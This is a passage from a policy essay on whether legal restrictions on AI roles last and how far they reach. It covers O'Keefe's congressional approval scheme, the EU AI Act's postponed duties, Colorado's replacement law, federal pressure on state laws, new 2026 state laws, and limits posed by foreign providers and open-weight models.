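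O'Keefe also proposed that AI agents should follow the law, but he concedes that this is not enough here. A capable system could find gaps in any statute, and using them would be legal. Congress also can't foresee every design choice, but it can judge a finished system, much as senators judge a nominee without a legal definition of good character.

1. Congress lists "Protected Use Cases", which might include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and military deployments inside the country.
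2. It prohibits AI in those uses by default, with exceptions for narrow systems and for development and testing.
3. An agency builds and tests a prototype, then sends Congress a report on the models, the safeguards, the test results, and who may use the system for what.
4. Congress negotiates changes and approves that particular system by an ordinary law, which can include an expiry date.
5. Officials who knowingly deploy an unapproved system face civil and criminal penalties, as do companies that knowingly help them.

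O'Keefe's scheme is a form of prior approval, like a Californian driving permit, but the executive applies and the legislature decides. At present, if Congress can't agree on a law about AI surveillance, the executive may do whatever older law allows. Under the scheme, the system would stay switched off unless Congress approved it.

That is also the main objection, because a divided Congress might block a system that finds kidnapped children as readily as one that profiles dissidents. O'Keefe accepts that Congress is gridlocked and short of technical knowledge. He proposes giving Congress its own research office, with separate staff for the majority and the minority and clearance to examine secret systems. This would help with the lack of knowledge more than the gridlock. It would also open part of Deeks's outer box, since people outside the executive would see a classified system before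 it was used.

The executive branch would still be partly responsible for enforcing the law against itself. Its Justice Department would decide whether to prosecute officials, and the president could pardon them. O'Keefe models the penalties on the Antideficiency Act, a nineteenth-century law that forbids officials to spend money that Congress has not granted. There seems to be no record of anyone being convicted under it. The threat to companies may work better, because a supplier's lawyers would know that the company could be prosecuted under the next administration for helping with an illegal deployment.

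The scheme would have covered only half of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Mass surveillance of Americans would probably have counted as domestic intelligence, so the Pentagon would have needed an act of Congress, and any supplier could have cited the statute instead of its own terms. O'Keefe does not suggest covering autonomous weapons abroad. Congress could add them, but it would then have to approve individual weapons systems in public or in closed session, possibly during a war.

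## Whether rules last and how far they reach

O'Keefe's scheme would keep an unapproved surveillance system switched off only as long as later Congresses left the scheme in force. Legislatures have already revised two of the most ambitious AI laws, the EU's AI Act and a 2024 Colorado act, before the laws' main duties took effect for companies. A rule that survives may still cover too little of the activity, because a company can keep offering a riskier product in other markets and anyone with the right hardware can run an open-weight model.

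### Why Europe postponed its high-risk duties

The AI Act states its duties for high-risk systems in general terms. Recruitment software, for example, must reach an appropriate level of accuracy. Technical standards are supposed to turn such phrases into tests that a company can run, and authorities presume that a provider following the official standards complies with the law. Without these standards, each provider has to devise its own tests without knowing whether a regulator will accept them.

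When the standards ran late, the Commission proposed starting the duties only once they were ready. The Parliament and the member states set fixed dates instead, as A&O Shearman (2026) reports. They delayed the duties for listed uses such as recruitment by 16 months, to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products by a year, to August 2028. The amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley (2026), six days before the old deadline for listed uses.

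Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says missing standards helped cause the delay. Cost and competition also played a part. The regulation's title includes the word "simplification", and the Commission presented the regulation as part of a wider effort to save European companies money and help them compete.

Fixed dates at least tell companies when to be ready. Under the Commission's version, the people writing the standards, many of whom come from the industry the law regulates, could have delayed the law by working slowly. But the legislature can also move a fixed date, as it just did, and it may face another request for delay in 2027 if the standards are still missing.

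The delay will also have effects after it ends. Orrick explains that a listed system already on the EU market before 2 December 2027 has to meet the requirements only if it is substantially modified after that date. A vendor that launches a CV-ranking tool in November 2027 could therefore sell it for years without meeting them, while a rival that launches the same tool in January 2028 would have to comply from the first day. This gives vendors a reason to launch early and then change as little as possible. The advantage may not last long for products built on chatbots, because providers replace the underlying models every few months, though it is unclear which replacements would count as substantial modifications. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 whether or not they are modified.

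The Digital Omnibus also loosened other parts of the Act. It narrowed the definition of a safety component, so AI used only for convenience or efficiency no longer counts unless its failure would endanger people. It simplified paperwork for firms with fewer than 750 employees and limited turnover. But it also added the ban on sexual imagery without consent and strengthened the AI Office. The public can easily picture the victims whom the imagery ban protects, while an applicant whom software ranks too low usually never finds out and so has less reason to complain to lawmakers about a postponed deadline.

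### What Colorado replaced

Colorado passed the first broad American law on AI in consequential decisions in 2024 and postponed it once, to 30 June 2026. In May 2026, before the law took effect, the legislature replaced it with SB 26-189. The comparison below draws on the official summary in the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) and ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

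| | 2024 act (SB 24-205) | Replacement (SB 26-189) |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | "High-risk" AI that is a substantial factor in decisions about jobs, education, health care and similar matters | Automated tools that process personal data and materially influence such decisions |
| Preventing discrimination | Developers and deployers must take reasonable care | No such duty |
| Checking the system | Deployers need a risk management policy and a yearly impact assessment | No such duty, but developers and deployers keep records for at least three years |
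| After an adverse decision | Reasons, correction of data, and appeal to a person where technically feasible | A plain description of the tool's role within 30 days, correction of data, and human review on request |
| Enforcement | Attorney general | Attorney general, who until 2030 must first allow 60 days to fix any breach that can be fixed |
| Start | 30 June 2026, but it never took effect | 1 January 2027 |

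Suppose a landlord in Denver rejects a woman because his screening software has attached somebody else's eviction to her record. Under the new law she can learn what part the software played, correct the record and ask a person to reconsider. These rights may help her more than an impact assessment she would never have read. But suppose the software scores everyone from one ethnic group slightly too low. No single applicant can see the pattern, and the new law no longer requires anyone to look for it. An applicant who learned of it could still sue under older discrimination law.

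The replacement is wider in one respect, because it drops the 2024 act's conditional exemptions for some federally regulated companies, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026). Breaches can cost up to $20,000 each, according to ArentFox Schiff.

The bill went from introduction to signature in two weeks, though Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* describes several years of negotiation between consumer advocates and business. It passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6. Senator Robert Rodriguez, a sponsor of the 2024 act, also sponsored its replacement. Many in the technology industry had warned that the old act would make companies avoid Colorado. They may have been sincere, but nobody can now check whether they were right, because the act never bound anyone.

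### The federal campaign against state laws

Colorado's legislators were also under pressure from Washington. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 against what he considered onerous state AI laws. A president cannot repeal a state law. Federal law overrides state law where Congress has legislated or where an agency uses a power Congress gave it, but Congress had passed no such law on AI, so the order relied on indirect measures. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the attorney general was to set up a task force to sue states, and the Commerce Department was to evaluate state AI laws and withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws conflicted with federal policy.

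The order named only one state AI law, Colorado's. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it on 9 April 2026, and two weeks later the Justice Department asked to join the case, its first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The department objected that the act forbade discrimination by AI but exempted systems that aim to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. Colorado agreed not to enforce the act against xAI until the court had considered the company's request to block it, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. The legislature replaced the act before any judge ruled on these arguments.

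In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal rules override laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. Colorado had already repealed its law by then (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

A later case in Minnesota went better for the state. Minnesota bans AI "nudification", which turns non-intimate pictures into realistic intimate images, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. Constantin (2026) reports in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* that the Justice Department backed xAI's challenge there too. On 4 September a federal judge refused to suspend the ban. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the main reasons were that xAI had waited about three months after the law passed before suing and had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. The company has appealed.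 Because the judge relied mostly on the delay, the ruling gives other states little guidance on whether such bans violate free speech.

Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) noted at the end of November that none of the main federal attempts to override state AI laws was a statute. Colorado is the clearest case where the order may have succeeded, but its influence there can't be separated from that of xAI's lawsuit and the long negotiations. By June, other states were increasingly regulating AI despite the order, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

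### Rules that legislatures added in 2026

Illinois enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in early July. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), Illinois was the third state, after California and New York, to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, and the first to require a yearly audit by an independent third party. A statement by the Illinois Senate Democrats says developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They must also publish redacted versions of their audits.

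Like the proposals in Congress, SB 315 targets severe risks from the most capable models and does not bar AI from any role. Its penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, are modest for the large companies that build these models, and the audits do not begin until January 2028 (Latham & Watkins, 2026). That gives the industry more than a year to lobby for changes, and lobbying before the rules took effect caused problems for the high-risk duties in Europe and Colorado.

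The Illinois act also reserves AI regulation to the state, so cities there can't write their own rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Chicago presumably couldn't pass a hiring law like New York City's. That may not matter much, since New York enforced its law badly, but most American bans on police facial recognition began in cities.

California's new laws restrict roles more directly. SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, requires a human to take part when employers use automated systems in decisions to discipline or dismiss workers. AB 1883 forbids workplace surveillance tools that predict a worker's emotional state, except for safety technology, and is similar to the EU's ban on emotion recognition at work. Blank Rome's *The BR Privacy, Security & AI Download* (2026) lists both among 13 AI laws that Governor Newsom signed this autumn. Newsom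 had vetoed an earlier No Robo Bosses bill in 2025, so a defeated restriction can return within a year. Senator Padilla hopes his therapy bill will too.

The laws that were set back in 2026 covered many sectors and required companies to do a lot of preparation, such as impact assessments and technical files. Several of those that advanced target a single act, such as firing someone by algorithm or digitally undressing someone in a photograph. This pattern is based on a handful of cases, and Newsom's veto of the therapy bill doesn't fit it. A plausible explanation is that a broad law gives every affected industry a reason to lobby against it at the same time, while the people who would benefit are hardly aware that they would.

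A law is probably also more likely to be repealed or changed before it takes effect, when companies can still save the whole cost of compliance. Afterwards they have already paid much of that cost, and those that complied may not want their rivals exempted. Legislators in both Europe and Colorado changed the duties before they took effect.

### After the midterm elections

The US elections of November 2026 made federal action against state AI laws less likely. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and increased their governorships to 30. More than half of the voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. Politicians pay attention to such answers, even though they are only a rough guide to what decided votes.

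In its July form, the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from placing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. It would not have affected state rules for deployers and users, which include most role restrictions. Representative Trahan's November revision would make the federal rules a minimum, overriding only weaker state laws. Somebody would still have to decide which law is stricter. A state law that required audits every two years but gave auditors wider access would be hard to rank against a federal law that required yearly audits with narrower access.

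Any such law will be difficult to pass. President Trump can veto it until January 2029, and Democrats are well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override him (290 seats in a full House and 67 in the Senate). They also lack the 60 Senate votes that most bills need to get past a filibuster. The states are therefore likely to remain the main source of American limits on AI roles for the next two years, and Democrats have just taken full control of six more states.

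### Does competition wear restrictions down?

Elections and lobbying explain why a particular rule survived a particular year. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and five colleagues, argues more generally that societies will find it harder and harder to keep AI out of roles. Applied to a legal restriction, the argument is roughly as follows.

1. Companies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers.
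2. As AI becomes cheaper and better than people at more tasks, an organisation that hands roles to AI gains on one that doesn't.
3. Organisations that want to hold back therefore lose business or influence, and the rest follow the leaders.
4. People whose work is no longer needed lose income and bargaining power. A government that can tax AI companies and staff its offices with software depends less on their consent.
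5. Those who profit from AI can spend their gains on lobbying and on shaping public opinion, so the restrictions that might have slowed the process become weaker too.

Limits on AI's roles can weaken without any AI system rebelling or breaking a law. Suppose two insurers handle the same number of claims, and one pays doctors to review every denial while the other leaves the work to software. The first has higher costs, so it raises its premiums and loses customers. A law like Arizona's prevents this by binding both insurers. But the medical associations that lobby for such laws depend on doctors' dues. If AI took over most of doctors' work, the associations would have fewer members and less money to defend the law, just when repealing it would save the most.

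In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor give reasons to doubt the early steps. They observe that races to the bottom on safety have been common, for example among steamboat operators, mines and meatpackers, and that ordinary regulation has dealt with them well. Such races happen when others bear the harm from a company's carelessness, and the law can make the company pay for that harm. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect that people will keep control of AI and that more and more jobs will consist of supervising it.

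Another reply, to the fourth step, is that people who lost their jobs to AI would keep their votes. Pensioners do little paid work, yet few politicians dare to cut pensions, because pensioners vote. People who lost their jobs could also use AI to organise and to read draft laws. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that votes have mattered partly because governments also needed the voters' work and taxes. There is a partial precedent in oil states, where many governments that rely on oil revenue answer less to their citizens. Norway is a counterexample, but it was a stable democracy before it found oil.

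The events of 2026 support the first half of the argument better than the second. Europe cited competitiveness when it postponed duties under its AI law, and Colorado was warned that companies would leave. But the people with the most to lose had not become weak. Psychologists and social workers lobbied for therapy bans, California's workers gained new protection against automated dismissal, and candidates campaigned on AI. The backlash may even be strongest now, while millions of people feel threatened and still have the income and organisations to respond.

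That does not refute Kulveit and colleagues, who describe a process that would take years and speed up as AI replaced more work. If they are right, restrictions should be hardest to keep in occupations where AI has already replaced most of the people, and easiest where the profession is still large. If legislatures keep renewing restrictions in heavily automated occupations in the 2030s, the fifth step of their argument is probably wrong.

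### When the provider is abroad

The AI Act covers companies anywhere in the world if they put an AI system on the EU market or if people in the EU use the system's output. A recruitment agency in Manila that uses AI to rank applicants for a warehouse in Dublin is therefore covered. Collecting a fine in Manila would be difficult, but the Irish authority can act against the employer in Dublin.

American states have less freedom to regulate across their borders, because the Constitution limits how far one state may burden commerce in the others. In its Colorado suit, xAI complained that the 2024 act applied to any system affecting even a single resident, wherever the developer had built or run it. No court decided whether that went too far, so the question will come up again with the next broad state law.

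Europe's influence also depends on what companies do where its law does not apply. Many companies extended European privacy standards to the rest of the world because they had rebuilt their data systems for Europe and saw no point in running a second, weaker version. Schwab and colleagues report an argument by Christoph that AI is different. A provider can sell the same model everywhere but give European customers a full set of risk assessments and disclosures and customers elsewhere much less documentation. Keeping two sets of documents costs little compared with the model itself.

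Schwab and colleagues contrast this with a reply by Iradukunda, who points out that the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models operate on the model itself. Customising a model for each market would be expensive, so companies that sign the code should apply it worldwide.

Both can be right about different duties.

| What the law requires | Cost of doing it only in one market | Likely effect elsewhere |
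|---|---|---|
| A technical file or risk assessment | Low: the product stays the same | Little |
| A notice, an age check or a filter on outputs | Fairly low: a hosted service can go by the user's location | Depends on the company |
| Safer training data, or training the model to refuse | High: the provider would need a second model to train, test and maintain | The safeguard usually travels with the model |

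Several companies have stopped offering or using an AI system in one place while keeping it elsewhere. Ash left Illinois but stayed open in other states, and one employer told Wright and colleagues that it used automated hiring tools for all jobs except those in New York. Cruise stopped its robotaxis across the country after losing its California permits, but it was also dealing with a national scandal. In its Colorado complaint, xAI claimed that compliance would mean "redesigning, retraining, or constraining the Grok model". Redesigning or retraining the model would have affected users in every state, but "constraining" it could mean only adding a filter for users in Colorado. xAI also had reason to exaggerate the burden, because it was suing to block the law.

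Most role restrictions belong in the first two rows, so they are unlikely to spread far by themselves. Their limited reach matters less than it would for a rule about biological weapons, where a disaster abroad can cross the border. The Illinois restriction is meant to protect patients in Illinois, so it succeeds if it works there.

A country without a leading AI company can still regulate the people who use AI on its territory. Schwab and colleagues found that prohibitions in the twenty jurisdictions they studied address what people do with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. They consider this a weakness because enforcement has to wait for harm. This is a serious problem for dangers that arise from a model's abilities. It is less of a problem for role restrictions, because a role is a way of using a system, and the law can require a licence or permit before that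 use begins.

### Models that nobody can recall

Regulators can't control how people use an open-weight model through its provider. When Italy blocked ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI could switch off the service for the whole country and later add the forms the regulator wanted. The maker of an open-weight model can delete the files from its website, but not from the computers of people who have already downloaded them. It receives no logs, so it can't tell whether somebody is using the model as a therapist. A user with some technical skill can also train the model further until it stops refusing certain requests.

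The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones, but they have tended to catch up with what closed models could do earlier. If a law made every closed provider block a newly discovered ability, an open-weight model might therefore still offer it later. For many roles there would be no wait, because they don't require the newest model. Chatbots have been comforting lonely people and drafting letters to landlords for years. Open-weight models already in circulation will remain good enough for such roles, even if the gap between open and closed models grows.

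Governments can slow the development of future open-weight models by controlling the chips used to train them. Lau and colleagues report that the US Commerce Department issued a rule in November to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips through data centres abroad. Such controls may widen the gap, but they can't recall a model that has already been released.

The law still applies to organisations that use open-weight models. A company in Milan that downloads one to rank job applicants has the same obligations as any other deployer, because the AI Act's exemption for open-source systems does not cover high-risk uses like this one. The largest models also need expensive servers, so many people use them through a hosting company, and a regulator can order that company to stop. Only people who run a smaller model privately on their own computers are almost completely beyond the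 law's reach, and the Act doesn't treat them as deployers anyway.

### Roles that need somebody else's cooperation

The law can still control driving and prescribing when the model is open-weight, because driving needs a public road and prescribing needs a pharmacist. The same is true of other roles in which the AI's output has no effect until an institution accepts it. A hospital decides which software its staff may use, and it could lose its licence and insurance if it breaks the rules. A bank needs a licence to lend, and its supervisor can inspect how it makes decisions. Even if software could write a better judgment than a court, only a court can issue one.

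Some roles depend on an institution that the state already supervises and can tell what to refuse. For these roles, it matters little that the provider is in another country or that nobody can recall the model. Therapy-like conversation, companionship and informal legal advice don't go through such an institution. Neither does making a sexual image, although a platform can refuse to host it.

An institution that could keep AI out of a role may also want to use AI in that role. A hospital saves money if software does a doctor's work, so it will resist a restriction for much the same reason as any other business, and may lobby for an exemption like the one Utah gave Doctronic.

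Institutions also tend to see only the finished product. In the Nippon Life case, the woman filed the motions under her own name, and a court clerk had little way of knowing that ChatGPT had prepared them. ChatGPT could therefore do much of a lawyer's work for her, even though the court could keep it from appearing as her lawyer. A court can still require the person who signs a filing to check the citations, and punish anyone who doesn't, whichever model wrote the text.
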